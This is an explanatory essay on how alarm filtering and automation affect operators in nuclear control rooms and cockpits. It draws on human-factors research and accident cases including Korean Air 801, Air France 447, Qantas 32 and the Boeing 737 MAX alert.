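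Faults missing from the model are a worse problem, because the probabilities of the listed states always add up to 100%. Suppose a blockage that is not in the model lowers the pressure at the first helium gauge but not at the second. The network can attribute the disagreement only to a faulty first gauge or to a leak combined with a faulty second gauge, and it assigns a 99% probability to the faulty first gauge. A temperature reading that would point an experienced controller to the blockage has no value in the calculation, because it cannot change the choice between the two listed explanations. An engineer could add a state called "something else", but would then have to specify which readings it produces and what the controller should do about it.

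Barry and colleagues wrote that, in their case, the possible faults of the manoeuvring engines and the valid responses to any combination of them were known in advance. That is more plausible for one engine during a short burn than for a whole nuclear plant. Some designers have built displays specifically for unforeseen faults. Vista let controllers call up any data by hand, but they still needed a reason to look, as with a list of suppressed alarms.

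The calculation also leaves out what operators learn during normal operation. While an engine runs normally, almost no reading would change the decision to leave it alone, so almost every reading has an EVRI of zero. But this is when operators learn how the gauges usually move together. Suppose the gauge that lost 3 units in the earlier example also teaches the operator something that raises the chance of a correct decision in a later emergency by 0.05. If that decision is also worth 100 units, the lesson is worth 5, which is more than the 3 lost, so the gauge should have stayed on the screen.

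Horvitz and Barry suggested using EVDI to train people in which information to look at, but the formula values information only for the current decision. According to Guo and Spiess, Noti and colleagues (2025) have since worked out how an algorithm should balance accuracy now against learning for later when choosing what to reveal to a person. To apply that in a control room, an engineer would have to estimate how much looking at a normal gauge reading today improves a decision months from now.

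## Whether filtering costs operators their understanding of the whole system

A decade before Vista, researchers worried that automation would stop operators learning from normal running. They argued that people who no longer handle a system's signals gradually lose the knowledge they need when the machine fails. If that also applies to alarm filters, operators in a control room with fewer alarms could work well for years and then cope badly with a serious fault.

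### The ironies of automation

*Flight-Deck Automation* (Wiener and Curry, 1980), a NASA paper, distinguishes between automating control and automating monitoring. An autopilot automates control, so the pilot has to monitor the machine. A warning system automates monitoring. It watches for the pilot's mistakes as well as for faults. An aircraft can have a lot of one kind of automation and little of the other. An alarm filter automates monitoring.

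Most of Wiener and Curry's evidence of lost skill concerned flying by hand. Airline trainers had noticed that copilots from highly automated wide-bodied jets flew less well by hand when they moved to older aircraft to become captains. One training manager wrote that good copilots had become inactive or complacent after eight or nine months on the L-1011, and that his airline had doubled part of their training. This evidence is anecdotal, and Wiener and Curry knew of no accident that investigators had blamed on lost flying skill.

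The aviation industry wanted "smart" warning systems that would rank alarms and remove obvious false ones. Wiener and Curry asked whether pilots would be able to check such complicated logic or would simply rely on it, and whether they would notice a wrongly ranked alarm. They also suspected that moderately reliable equipment might be the most dangerous. Operators expect unreliable equipment to fail and get plenty of practice, while they seldom have to step in when equipment is very reliable. With moderately reliable equipment, they come to trust it and are unprepared when it fails. But Wiener and Curry also credited one automatic monitor, the ground proximity warning, with a dramatic fall in crashes into terrain, despite its frequent false alarms.

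The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge made the best-known version of the argument in *Ironies of Automation* (1983). She pointed out that designers who consider the operator unreliable automate whatever they can and leave the operator the tasks they do not know how to automate. One of those tasks is taking over when the automation fails, which requires more skill than normal operation.

Bainbridge described two kinds of knowledge that operators need when they take over from an automated system. One is long-term knowledge of how the process behaves. People acquire this knowledge by using it and seeing the results, and they recall it less easily if they seldom use it. The other is a picture of what the process is doing now. Manual operators sometimes arrived 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to build this picture, but an operator who has to take over suddenly has no time to do so. Bainbridge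 also reported a concern that the automated plants of the day depended on skills their operators had learned by running plants manually, which the next generation would not have.

Bainbridge's argument about alarms applies to filtering. Even highly motivated people cannot keep their attention on a display for more than about half an hour if little happens on it, so a plant needs automatic alarms, and then somebody has to notice if the alarm system stops working. Making operators keep a log does not solve this, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. Frequent alarms, however, give operators a lot of experience in thinking about the process. Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need an operator to intervene, may require the most operator training. A filter that removes alarms may also remove some of the experience operators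 get from responding to them.

Training also has limits, since nobody can simulate a fault that nobody has thought of. Bainbridge recommended teaching general problem-solving strategies instead of fixed responses. Hollnagel and Dekker (2024) extend her argument in *The ironies of 'human factors'*. They argue that the field's usual remedies (training, procedures, design and more automation) can also make the original problem worse. Wiener came to favour a different remedy, arguing in a later article that pilots should return to a more active role in controlling the aircraft, with computers supporting their decisions.

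### From fewer signals to a slower recovery

Wiener and Curry give an example of how readings fit together. An aircraft is 100 miles from its destination and flying at 200 miles an hour, so it will arrive in half an hour. It burns 100 gallons an hour, so it needs 50 gallons, but it has only 40. The pilot discovers the shortage by combining these numbers, none of which is alarming alone.

A computer could do this calculation and alert the pilot only when fuel ran short. If the fuel-flow sensor failed and read 70 gallons an hour, the computer would calculate that the aircraft needed 35 gallons and give no alert. A pilot who regularly works out the fuel by hand would probably recognise 70 as too low for that aircraft, but one who has relied on the alert for years may not know the normal figure.

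The case against filtering generalises this example in four steps:

1. The filter shows operators fewer signals.
2. Operators get less practice in relating one signal to another.
3. Their mental model, meaning their internal picture of how the parts of the plant affect each other, becomes weaker or never develops.
4. When the filter or the automation fails, they take longer to work out what is happening.

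The second step matters most for events that are already uncommon. If a certain pump trips once a month at a plant with five crews, each crew sees about two or three trips a year. If a filter always hides the resulting low-flow alarm, a new operator could work there for several years without learning how long the flow normally takes to fall.

Filtering may not erode operators' understanding of the whole system, because they also learn from gauges, trend graphs, training and colleagues. A crew that no longer has to silence dozens of nuisance alarms also has more time to study the plant, which could strengthen its mental model. Which effect is larger is an empirical question, but experiments usually last hours or days, so most can test the final step in the proposed causal chain but not the slow loss of knowledge that is supposed to precede it.

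### A small window on a large plant

Computer screens can have a similar effect even if no software hides an alarm. Suppose a plant's displays fill 60 pages and an operator's screens can show four at once. If water is leaking from one system into another, one page shows a level falling slowly and another shows a level rising slowly. Each change looks minor, and nobody sees them together unless somebody opens both pages at the same time.

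A filter can narrow this view further by determining which page the operator opens. If the first alarm leads to the page with the falling level, the operator may look for a leak there and never open the page with the second level. On an old wall of gauges, the operator might have noticed the second level while walking past.

Bainbridge discussed displays that show only the data relevant to the plant's current mode, such as start-up or routine running. She warned that a display ideal for normal conditions can camouflage an abnormal one as it develops. She advised that some information should always be visible, and that operators should not have to switch pages to learn of trouble elsewhere in the process or to gather what they need for a single decision. She also suggested letting operators design their own displays, which would give them a reason to think about how the plant fits together.

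An automatic controller can also hide a fault by correcting for it until it no longer can. Wiener and Curry describe a Boeing 707 cruising at 36,000 feet whose autopilot disengaged so gently that the crew did not notice. The aircraft entered a steep spiral and lost 30,000 feet before the crew regained control. Under Bainbridge's rule, automatic systems should fail obviously. A filter that wrongly hides an alarm breaks this rule because the screen still looks normal.

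Bainbridge also had doubts about displays that are very easy to read. Research on memory suggested that people remember information better if they have had to think about its meaning, so she wondered whether operators would learn much about a plant from a display that required little thought. She offered this as speculation, and it conflicts with the usual aim of making displays easy to read.

### What happens when the automation fails

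In *The out-of-the-loop performance problem and level of control in automation* (1995), Endsley and Kiris automated a navigation task with an expert system, a program that applies rules taken from human experts, and then made the program fail. People with lower situation awareness took longer to make decisions after the failure. The loss of awareness depended largely on how much control people had kept. Endsley and Kiris thought the most likely cause was that people were passively receiving answers instead of working them out. SA Technologies, a consultancy on situation awareness, lists reduced vigilance and changes in the feedback people get from the system as other possible causes.

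A 2014 meta-analysis by Onnasch and colleagues, which Johnson (2025) still cites as showing a clear trade-off, combined 18 experiments that each compared at least two degrees of automation. A system counted as more automated if it did more of a given task or took over a later part of the work, such as choosing an action as well as diagnosing the problem. The researchers ranked the versions in each experiment by degree of automation and by results, then calculated how well the two rankings agreed. A correlation of +1 means that the measured result rose with every increase in automation, −1 that it fell with every increase, and 0 that there was no relationship.

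| Measure | Experiments | Average correlation with degree of automation |
|---|---|---|
| Performance while the automation worked | 16 | +0.51 |
| Performance after the automation failed | 9 | −0.34 |
| Workload, as rated by participants | 12 | −0.24 |
| Situation awareness | 11 | −0.29 |

With more automation, people performed better while it worked but worse when it stopped working. Researchers call this the *lumberjack effect*, after the idea that taller trees fall harder.

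The evidence that more automation causes harm is weaker than the table suggests. Awareness fell with more automation in five of the 11 experiments, did not change in four and rose in two. *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (Endsley and Kaber, 1999) describes one of the two in which it rose. The meta-analysis also tested only for effects in the predicted direction. If it had tested for effects in either direction, the probability of a result this strong arising by chance would have been about 6% for performance after a failure and 10% for awareness, both above the usual 5% limit.

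Onnasch and colleagues concluded that the harm was greatest when automation began to choose actions as well as analyse information. In the experiments that crossed this line, the correlation with performance after a failure was −0.90. But only two of those six experiments had measured performance after a failure, and the same small group of researchers, including two of the meta-analysis's authors, ran both. The idea is plausible, since people who still choose their own actions have to keep thinking about the system, but two experiments from one group are weak evidence for it.

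### Professionals and the missing trade-off

Most of the participants in these 18 experiments were students. Jamieson and Skraaning argue in *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design* that the results therefore apply to simple tasks that a student can learn in a few hours, and may not apply to a nuclear plant. They picked out the four experiments with other participants and added a then-unpublished one of their own. Their experiment compared four levels of automation for carrying out procedures, using licensed nuclear operators in a full-scope simulator, which reproduces an entire control room. The table gives the same kind of correlation as before.

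| Participants | Routine performance | Performance after a failure | Situation awareness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Military personnel working outside their speciality | −0.82 | Not reported | 0 |
| Active-duty military personnel with a futuristic task | 0 | Not reported | 0 |
| Air traffic controllers | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Airline pilots | +1 | Not reported | Not reported |
| Licensed nuclear operators | 0 | Not reported | +1 |

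None of these experiments found that automation reduced awareness, and among the nuclear operators awareness rose with more automation. Automation accounted for about 30% of the variation in their awareness once other known influences were set aside, which is a large effect. Perhaps the operators had more time to follow the plant because a program carried out the routine steps. But the benefit in routine performance had also largely disappeared, appearing only among the pilots.

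The table has much less evidence about recovery. Only the experiment with air traffic controllers has a result for performance after a failure, and it found no effect in either direction. The table therefore casts doubt on the claim that automation usually reduces professionals' awareness, but it has almost no bearing on the claim that they recover badly when automation fails.

Jamieson and Skraaning had grown sceptical during two decades of experiments on trust in automation, types of automation and automated procedures. In *Apostasy in Level of Automation Modelling* (2018), they list this work, which goes back to 1997, and question whether anyone can rank real systems by how automated they are. Several airlines had taught pilots a fixed hierarchy of automation levels and then dropped it, because pilots combine the autopilot, automatic throttle and other features in ways that do not fit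 on a single scale.

*The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings* (2019) set out to test the lumberjack effect with expert operators doing realistic tasks in a full-scope nuclear simulator, and concluded that the predicted trade-offs were absent. In *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect* ("DOA" stands for degree of automation), Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues replied that the simulation, the measures and the results did not support so strong a claim. Both sides have a point, since experiments on students may not predict what a licensed crew will do, but a few experiments with small numbers of experts can easily miss a real effect, as the Halden alarm study could have.

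### How far these experiments apply to filters

Nearly all of this research concerns machines that decide or act. A widely used scheme divides automation into four stages: gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. An alarm filter works at the first stage, and also at the second if it combines alarms into a diagnosis such as "probable loss of main feedwater".

Filters and decision-making machines fail in different ways. When an autopilot stops working, the pilot may be out of practice but can still see the instruments. When a filter wrongly hides an alarm, the operator may be well practised from making the decisions, but is missing information. Practice helps only if the operator has some reason to look for that information. An autopilot's failure also eventually shows in how the aircraft flies, whereas a hidden alarm may leave no trace on the screen.

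The experiments on decisions are therefore only indirect evidence for or against filters. If people lose awareness because they passively accept a machine's answers, a filter that names the likely cause of a disturbance carries some of the same risk. A filter that only removes "pump running" messages probably carries very little, because it leaves all the reasoning to the operator. Both would fall on the safer side of the line drawn in the meta-analysis. However, the meta-analysis found no degree of automation below which the benefits came without drawbacks, and it casts doubt on the common advice that a medium level is best.

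The closest direct evidence is still the Halden alarm experiment of 2000, in which crews' awareness fell during a scenario when the system suppressed alarms, although chance could explain that result. The experiment could not test for a slow loss of knowledge, because the crews had trained with ordinary alarms. A better test would train two groups of new operators for several months, one with the alarms for each fault's consequences hidden and the other with every alarm visible. Both groups would then face an unfamiliar fault on the same unfiltered display. If the first group took longer to diagnose it, that would be evidence that filtering had weakened their understanding.

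### Showing the limits that physics sets

*Ecological interface design*, which Jens Rasmussen and Kim Vicente developed, helps overloaded operators by showing them the physical constraints that the plant must obey in every event, such as the conservation of mass and energy. A filter, by contrast, depends on its designer to predict which signals will matter in each event. Even an unforeseen fault cannot create or destroy water, so it shows up on an ecological display as measurements that don't balance.

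Suppose a steam generator takes in 500 kilograms of water a second and gives off 500 kilograms of steam. Turning each kilogram of that water into steam takes about 1.84 megajoules, so the reactor supplies 920 megawatts. An automatic controller keeps the water level steady by adjusting the inflow. The table compares normal running with two leaks of 10 kilograms a second, one in the water pipe after the flow meter and the other in the steam pipe before the steam meter.

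| | Normal | Water leak | Steam leak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Water in, as measured (kg/s) | 500 | 510 | 500 |
| Steam out, as measured (kg/s) | 500 | 500 | 490 |
| Missing mass (kg/s) | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| Heat from the reactor (MW) | 920 | 920 | 920 |
| Heat in the measured steam (MW) | 920 | 920 | 902 |
| Missing heat (MW) | 0 | 0 | 18 |

The controller keeps the level the same in all three cases, so a level alarm never sounds and the leak stays hidden, as Bainbridge warned. A balance display could draw the water and steam flows as two bars side by side, with a line joining their tops. When the level is steady, the line should be horizontal, and a tilt means that mass is missing. A second pair of bars does the same for heat. If mass is missing but heat is not, the plant is losing water before the reactor heats it. If both are missing, it is losing steam.

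No engineer had to write a rule for either leak or list it as a possible fault. Operators also practise relating signals every time they look at the display, including on ordinary days, which answers the second step of the argument against filtering.

This is the strongest case for the design, but the example also shows its limits. A steam meter that reads 2% low produces the same numbers as the steam leak, so the operator needs another measurement to tell them apart. Small leaks are also hard to detect. If each flow meter is typically wrong by 1%, or 5 kilograms a second, the difference between two of them is typically wrong by about 7 kilograms a second, so a leak of 10 is barely distinguishable from meter error.

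Another objection is that engineers have to work out the balances for the whole plant and may need to add sensors where flows enter and leave each part. Dozens of vessels would need dozens of balances, which would either clutter the overview or spread across many pages, so that operators would again see only a small part of the plant at a time. Operators would also need training to interpret a tilted line. Bainbridge noted that operators think about a process at different levels of abstraction, but she doubted that they could use, or choose between, many different displays under time pressure.

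Evidence on whether such displays work is mixed. A 2008 evaluation of ecological displays for nuclear plants, by Burns, Jamieson, Skraaning and colleagues, concentrated on situation awareness. Onnasch and colleagues cite it among the studies suggesting that clear displays of an automated process help people respond when the automation fails. A NASA presentation likewise states that transparency can reduce the problems caused by a high degree of automation. But Onnasch and colleagues found no effect of display type across their 18 experiments. They were reluctant to conclude that displays do not help, because the comparison had little statistical power.

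A plant could use both approaches. It could calculate balance displays for its main systems from the raw measurements, keep them always in view, and suppress redundant alarms elsewhere. The operator would then have one view of the plant that did not depend on anyone's judgement about which alarms matter.

### Why measures of understanding disagree

Claims about lost awareness depend on how researchers measure it, and the common methods measure different things.

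| Method | What the researcher does | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Freezing the simulation (SAGAT) | Stops the scenario, blanks the screens and asks about the plant | Tests what people remember, including facts they could have looked up |
| Live questions (SPAM) | Asks questions while the displays stay on, and times the answers | Adds work, and a question can prompt people to look |
| Self-rating (SART) | Asks people how well they understood the situation | People cannot report what they failed to notice |
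| Performance | Infers understanding from what people did | People can act correctly without understanding, by following a procedure |

Questions asked when a simulation freezes and operators' self-ratings can both favour an operator who misses a fault over one who finds it. Suppose an operator misses a slow leak. The operator answers nine out of ten questions correctly, because only one is about the leaking system, and gives a high self-rating, because nothing seemed to go wrong. But the performance score is zero, because the leak continued. A colleague who finds the leak at once might concentrate on it so closely that they answer only five questions correctly, and might give a low self-rating because the event was confusing.

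The meta-analysis combined several of these methods. It counted some mistakes as signs of low awareness, such as following bad advice from the automation or failing to act when the automation gave no alert. That is reasonable if awareness is hard to observe directly. But it makes the link between low awareness and poor performance when automation fails less informative, because the same kind of mistake is some of the evidence for both.

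*A Dynamic Bayesian and Machine Learning Framework for Quantitative Evaluation and Prediction* (Chen, Jia and colleagues, 2026) proposes replacing simulator freezes and questionnaires with a running estimate of nuclear operators' awareness. The researchers used 212 event reports from Chinese plants to work out how 11 factors, including training, stress and interface design, affect one another. They then trained a neural network to predict operators' SART scores, with an average error of 13.8%. Training quality and stress had the most influence on the estimates.

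The method would let control room staff watch for falling awareness during an event, which a questionnaire cannot do. But the network learned to predict self-ratings, which Chen and colleagues criticise as subjective, so it would tend to give a high score to an operator who felt confident but had missed the leak. Chen and colleagues also take the lack of a statistically significant difference between predicted and actual scores as a sign of agreement, which it need not be.

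### Simulator studies since 2024

*Optimizing Human-Computer Collaboration in Nuclear Control Rooms* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) compared degrees of automation in a simulated steam-generator task. Two of the most automated designs gave the best combined results, one of them "consensual operation", in which the human and the machine have to agree. This fits the usual finding that automation helps while it works. A combined score does not show how operators would manage if the automation stopped, so the result is compatible with both the lumberjack effect and Jamieson and Skraaning's doubts about it.

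A larger experiment included a direct comparison of alarm displays. In *Exploring the Influence of Human System Interfaces*, Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues (2024) had 92 volunteers, in four groups of 23, run a simulated formaldehyde plant with 80 alarms. The first group had white alarms and paper procedures. The second had the same procedures but alarms coloured yellow, orange or red by priority. The third also had procedures on a screen, and the fourth had an AI system that recommended actions. Each volunteer dealt with three faults, the last of which set off an alarm flood.

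Only the first two groups show the effect of the alarm display alone, because the procedures also changed in the others. The second group rated the support from its procedures slightly higher than the other groups did, and its ratings of the alarm priorities stayed the same across all three faults. These ratings are opinions about the tools, not measures of performance. The volunteers were mostly master's students in chemical engineering, with an average age of 25, so Jamieson and Skraaning's objection to student participants applies here too.

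Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues (2025), in *Managing the unexpected*, describe the coloured alarms as a system for filtering out non-critical ones. According to the earlier article, though, the two designs differ in colour and priority, which means the system ranks alarms. The experiment therefore provides evidence on whether ranking alarms helps people, but little on the effects of hiding them.

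The second article also looks for signs of trouble in the simulator's records, such as how quickly people reacted, which alarms they silenced and how many plant diagrams they opened. A real control room could collect these data without stopping work or attaching sensors to anyone, but interpreting them is harder. An operator who opens several diagrams when one would do may be lost or checking how the fault is affecting the rest of the plant, and the record looks the same in both cases.

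## Aviation accidents in which alerts were withheld or overwhelmed the crew

Unlike experiments, accident investigations examine display rules that had been in use for years before someone needed the information they withheld. Investigations show little about how often such rules help, because nobody investigates flights on which withholding a nuisance alert did no harm. Investigators seldom blame an accident on a display alone, since people usually had other chances to prevent it.

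### A warning switched off over Guam

In 1977 the FAA began adding *minimum safe altitude warning* software to its airport radar systems. The software compares each aircraft's reported altitude with a stored terrain map. If an aircraft is too low, or soon will be, the software alerts the air traffic controller, who has to radio the warning to the pilots.

On 6 August 1997, Korean Air flight 801, a Boeing 747, hit a hill about three miles short of the runway at Guam, killing 228 of the 254 people on board. *Controlled Flight Into Terrain, Korean Air Flight 801* (2000), by the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates US air accidents, found that the Federal Aviation Administration had deliberately turned off the low-altitude warning system within 54 nautical miles of the radar. The system was meant to cover a radius of 55 nautical miles, so it worked only in a ring one mile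 wide, about 3.6% of the original area. An aircraft flying straight in at 240 knots would cross the ring in 15 seconds and have no protection from the system for the rest of its approach.

The FAA inhibited minimum safe altitude warnings (MSAW) at Guam to stop nuisance alerts. The NTSB's *Guam ARTS-11A MSAW Chronology* (1997) describes the change, prepared in March 1993, as a temporary measure until somebody found a better solution. It took effect in February 1995 and was still in force two and a half years later. Nobody had documented the agreement behind it. FAA evaluators noticed the inhibition in July 1995 but listed it as an "informational" item, which required no action. A new version of the software carried it over in April 1996, and the next evaluation, in April 1997, did not mention it.

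The FAA already knew that this kind of filter could be dangerous. In 1989 a USAir Boeing 737 hit transmission cables while approaching Kansas City, in an area where the FAA had inhibited the same warning to reduce false alerts. The NTSB asked the FAA to keep such areas as small as possible. The FAA changed its instructions to radar facilities, and the NTSB closed the matter in January 1994, the same month the FAA's technical centre delivered the Guam software.

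After the accident, investigators simulated the flight with the system's original settings, and the alert appeared 64 seconds before the crash. A second version of the warning, on the radar display for aircraft en route, was still working at Guam, but its alert was silent and appeared only 6 seconds before the crash.

The airport version compared an aircraft's path with a sloping line just below the normal descent to the runway, while the en-route version used one fixed altitude for the whole approach. If the sloping line rises 300 feet for every mile from the runway, it is 1,500 feet above the runway five miles out, so an aircraft at 1,200 feet there sets off an alert. With a fixed limit of 300 feet, the same aircraft could descend another 900 feet before setting off an alert, and it might hit a 400-foot hill on the way.

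The NTSB concluded that 64 seconds would have been enough to prevent the accident. That may be optimistic. The pilots had already switched to the control tower's radio frequency, and the tower had no radar display certified for use. The approach controller would have had to notice the alert and call the tower, the tower controller to call the pilots, and the pilots to react. If each step had an 80% chance of happening in time, the chance of all four would be about 41%. The approach controller was also not watching the flight, although the rules required it. The recordings show no radio or telephone activity by him from 21 seconds before the crash. But an audible alarm is meant to attract the attention of someone who is looking elsewhere.

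The aircraft's ground proximity system also warned the pilots. When it announced "sink rate", a crew member answered that the sink rate was okay. Twelve seconds before the crash, it announced that they had reached their minimum height. The NTSB calculated that the aircraft would probably have cleared the hill by about 450 feet if the crew had begun to climb then. The first officer called for a climb six seconds after that announcement, but the captain responded too late.

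The NTSB named the captain's poor execution of the approach and his colleagues' failure to monitor it as the probable cause. It listed his fatigue, the airline's training and the FAA's inhibition of the warning as contributing factors. Korean Air's pilots had trained repeatedly on the same few approaches. None required them to fly past a distance beacon and then measure the remaining distance to the runway from it, as the Guam approach did.

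Another cockpit instrument may have misled the captain. The crew knew that the radio signal guiding aircraft down to the runway was off for repairs, but during the approach the captain said it was working. A small flag should cover the instrument when it has no valid signal. Tests by Korean Air and the Korean regulator showed that a stray radio signal could hide the flag and centre the needle. An FAA engineer explained that the receiver responds to two tones, which also occur in voices and music. The tests did not try to reproduce the accident conditions, so they show only that such a false reading was possible.

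The FAA restored the Guam warning 17 days after the crash, with new settings to reduce false alerts, so it could evidently have run the system with a narrower filter all along. Controllers then received about 18 nuisance alarms a day. If one real emergency occurred each year, only about one alarm in 6,600 would be real, which makes the wish to be rid of them understandable. The FAA's later account of the accident, *Boeing 747-300*, attributes the inhibition to "reliability concerns" but omits the NTSB's further finding that the agency had failed to manage the system adequately.

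The FAA checked its warning systems outside Guam and found a previously unknown inhibited area at Florence, South Carolina. A survey of ten sites found three with wrong altitude settings, two of which were hundreds of feet too low. The FAA then centralized control of software changes and began flight-testing the warning whenever it commissioned a new radar. The Guam tower did not receive audible alarms until October 1999, more than two years after the accident.

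### A stall warning that stopped during the stall

At Guam, the FAA had disabled the low-altitude warning long before the flight arrived. On Air France flight 447, the stall warning sounded at first, then stopped while the aircraft was still in danger.

Air France Flight 447 was crossing the Atlantic from Rio de Janeiro to Paris on 1 June 2009 with 228 people on board. According to the *Final Report on the accident on 1st June 2009* (2012) by the BEA, France's accident investigation agency, ice crystals probably blocked the probes that measure airspeed. The speed readings became unreliable and the autopilot disconnected. The captain had left the cockpit to rest, and the two copilots lost control of the flight path. The Airbus A330 stalled and remained stalled until it hit the sea less than four and a half minutes after the first false readings, killing everyone on board.

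A wing stalls, losing much of its lift, when the angle at which it meets the air, called the *angle of attack*, becomes too steep. To recover, the pilot must lower the nose to reduce this angle. Vanes on the A330's fuselage measure the angle, and the aircraft sounds a stall warning when the angle becomes too large.

AVweb's *Air France Flight 447 Final Report* describes how the stall warning sounded continuously for 54 seconds without either pilot mentioning it. The warning was the clearest sign of the problem, but it stopped within seconds of the captain's return to the cockpit, so he missed almost all of it.

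The warning stopped because of a *validity check*, a rule that discards sensor data the computer classifies as unreliable. According to ATC Network's *Initial accident investigation report on the Airbus A330-203 flight AF 447*, the aircraft's systems discard the angle of attack when the measured speed is below 60 knots. Below 30 knots, they also treat the speed as invalid.

This rule makes sense on the ground, where too little air moves past a vane to align it. In a deep stall, however, air strikes a forward-facing speed probe from well below, which makes the probe read too low. This low reading can silence the stall warning during a stall. The airliner's designers might reasonably have thought that the rule would never matter in flight, because an airliner cannot fly normally at 60 knots. The table shows how the warning can be silenced, using invented figures for an aircraft whose warning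 sounds above 10 degrees.

| Situation | Angle of attack | Measured speed | Stall warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal flight | 3° | 250 knots | Silent |
| Stall begins | 12° | 150 knots | Sounds |
| Deep stall | 40° | 50 knots | Silent |
| Pilot lowers the nose | 30° | 80 knots | Sounds |
| Recovery complete | 5° | 200 knots | Silent |

When a pilot in the deep stall correctly lowers the nose, the warning starts. If the pilot takes this as a sign of a mistake and raises the nose again, the warning stops.

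This is the same weakness as in a dark cockpit panel, where one cause can disable both a system and its alert. The weakness is also hard to find by testing, because test pilots and engineers would have to examine the warning in a state airliners are designed never to enter.

The pilots did not respond to the stall warning during the 54 seconds when it was sounding, which its later silence cannot explain. The Flight Safety Foundation reports that they either thought the warnings were false or mistook the shaking of the aircraft for a sign that it was flying too fast. The BEA's account of the causes starts with the blocked probes, followed by inappropriate control movements, a failure to connect the lost speed readings with the right procedure, and a failure to recognise the stall. When the warning later stopped, the crew, and especially the captain, lost a cue that might have helped them during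 the remaining two and a half minutes or so.

The BEA also noted that the A330 did not show pilots the angle of attack directly. A gauge might have helped early in the stall, when the values were still valid. But a gauge that used the stall warning's validity check would have gone blank when the warning stopped.

The BEA issued 41 recommendations, on subjects including pilot training and cockpit design. In one, it asked EASA to require a review of how stall warnings work when measured speeds are very low. In an online pilots' forum discussion of this recommendation (Owain Glyndwr and DozyWannabe, 2012), Owain Glyndwr replied that a European rule already dealt with the problem. As he quotes it, the rule requires a stall warning to continue until the angle of attack has fallen back to about where the warning began. A forum post is weak evidence of what the rule required and when, but following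 the principle would prevent this kind of silence.

That principle conflicts with EASA's refusal, described earlier, to let Airbus keep displaying alerts after the data behind them is lost. The argument for keeping the warning is stronger for a stall, because a few seconds of unnecessary warning matter much less than silence during a real stall. A designer could also replace the sound with a message that the stall warning is unavailable, so that the crew would not mistake missing data for a recovery.

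### More than 50 messages on Qantas 32

On 4 November 2010 an engine on a Qantas Airbus A380 broke apart as the aircraft climbed through 7,000 feet after leaving Singapore, and pieces tore into the wing and fuselage. The pilots heard two loud bangs and saw the ECAM screen fill with messages, according to the Flight Safety Foundation's account of the official investigation. Australian Aviation's *ATSB highlight's QF32 crew's "professional" response* cites other reports of more than 50 warnings.

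ECAM can combine the messages that follow from an ordinary engine failure, because engineers know which generator and pump depend on that engine. On this flight, debris cut through two wiring bundles and damaged about 650 wires. Most of the affected systems failed because of damage to their wiring, and a single bundle may carry wires for otherwise unrelated systems. No sensor could detect that debris had cut the wiring in the left wing, so ECAM could not show a single cause in place of the separate faults.

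A cut wire can also make a working part look broken. If the wire from a running pump's pressure sensor is cut, the computer may report a pump fault. The crew then has to work out which messages come from real failures and which come from missing data.

More filtering might have helped a little. Suppose 15 of 50 messages follow from the loss of the engine and one message replaces them. If each of the remaining 36 takes a minute to read and deal with, the crew saves 14 minutes but still has more than half an hour of work. A broader filter, such as one that hid other engine messages after an engine failure, could have been dangerous. It would have removed the message that engines 1 and 4 were running in a degraded mode, which does not follow from the failure of engine 2.

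A display organised around what the aircraft could still do would probably have been more useful. Nuclear plants adopted this approach after Three Mile Island, with displays of critical safety functions. An aircraft version could show whether the pilots could still steer, slow down and stop, and list the relevant faults under each. It would still depend on sensors, and some of their wires might also be cut.

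The Australian Transport Safety Bureau's summary, *In-flight uncontained engine failure Airbus A380-842, VH-OQA, overhead Batam Island, Indonesia* (2013), records that the crew completed the required actions for a "multitude of system failures" and landed safely back in Singapore. The bureau's commissioner, Martin Dolan, praised their methodical assessment of the messages. The outcome shows that a skilled crew can cope with many messages when the aircraft remains controllable and they have time to read them. The crew of Air France 447 had less than four and a half minutes, too little time to work through a similar list at a minute per message.

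The ATSB asked the FAA and EASA to apply the lessons of the accident to their guidance on protecting airframes against debris from a broken engine. Better protection would mean fewer messages for the crew, because debris that cuts fewer wires causes fewer faults.

### The missing alert on the Boeing 737 MAX

On the Air France flight, computers discarded angle-of-attack readings because the measured speed was too low. The two Boeing 737 MAX crashes involved the opposite danger, an aircraft acting on a false reading. The crashes, off Indonesia in October 2018 and in Ethiopia in 2019, killed 346 people. The Independent's *FAA restores Boeing's ability to certify Max jets for flight* reports that the crashes were later blamed on new software Boeing had developed for the aircraft. The software, called MCAS, could push the nose down when a faulty sensor indicated that the angle of attack was too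 high.

The 737 MAX has two angle-of-attack vanes, and its computers could compare their readings. If one vane reads 20 degrees and the other 5, at least one must be wrong, and an alert called "AOA disagree" was supposed to warn the pilots. Unlike the check on the Air France A330, this comparison does not depend on airspeed.

On some Boeing 737 Max aircraft, the alert for disagreement between the angle-of-attack sensors could not appear. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Boeing says pilot alert on 737 Max was 'not activated as intended'* (2019), the alert worked only if the airline had bought a separate indicator that displayed the angle of attack. Boeing had intended the alert to be a standard feature that worked without the optional indicator, but the display software linked the two.

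Boeing's engineers discovered the mistake in 2017. AIN's *Boeing Describes Why Max Did Not Carry Disagree Alert* (2019) reports that the company reviewed it, decided it did not affect safety and took no further action. Boeing told neither the FAA nor airlines until after the first crash, so a pilot who believed the alert was standard could have taken its absence as a sign that the sensors agreed.

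Boeing gave several reasons for thinking the alert unnecessary:

- In a statement reproduced in Arabian Aerospace's *Boeing releases statement on 737 MAX disagree alert*, it did not consider the alert a safety feature.
- In Boeing's *737 MAX Software Updates*, it argued that the standard display already showed everything pilots needed to fly safely, such as the aircraft's attitude, altitude, heading and vertical speed, and that the angle of attack was supplementary.
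- In Boeing's *737 MAX Updates* (2019), it added that checklists, training and recommended actions relied on those main readings and not on the alert.
- It also said that some airlines did not want the angle of attack on their main flight display, which was why Boeing sold the indicator as an option.

None of these reasons concerns pilots' workload. The last one explains why the indicator was optional, but not why the alert depended on it.

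The most serious argument is that the alert was unnecessary because no procedure in the checklists used it. This is partly circular, since Boeing could have written a procedure that did. The minimum inventory for nuclear control rooms has the same weakness because it also starts from existing procedures.

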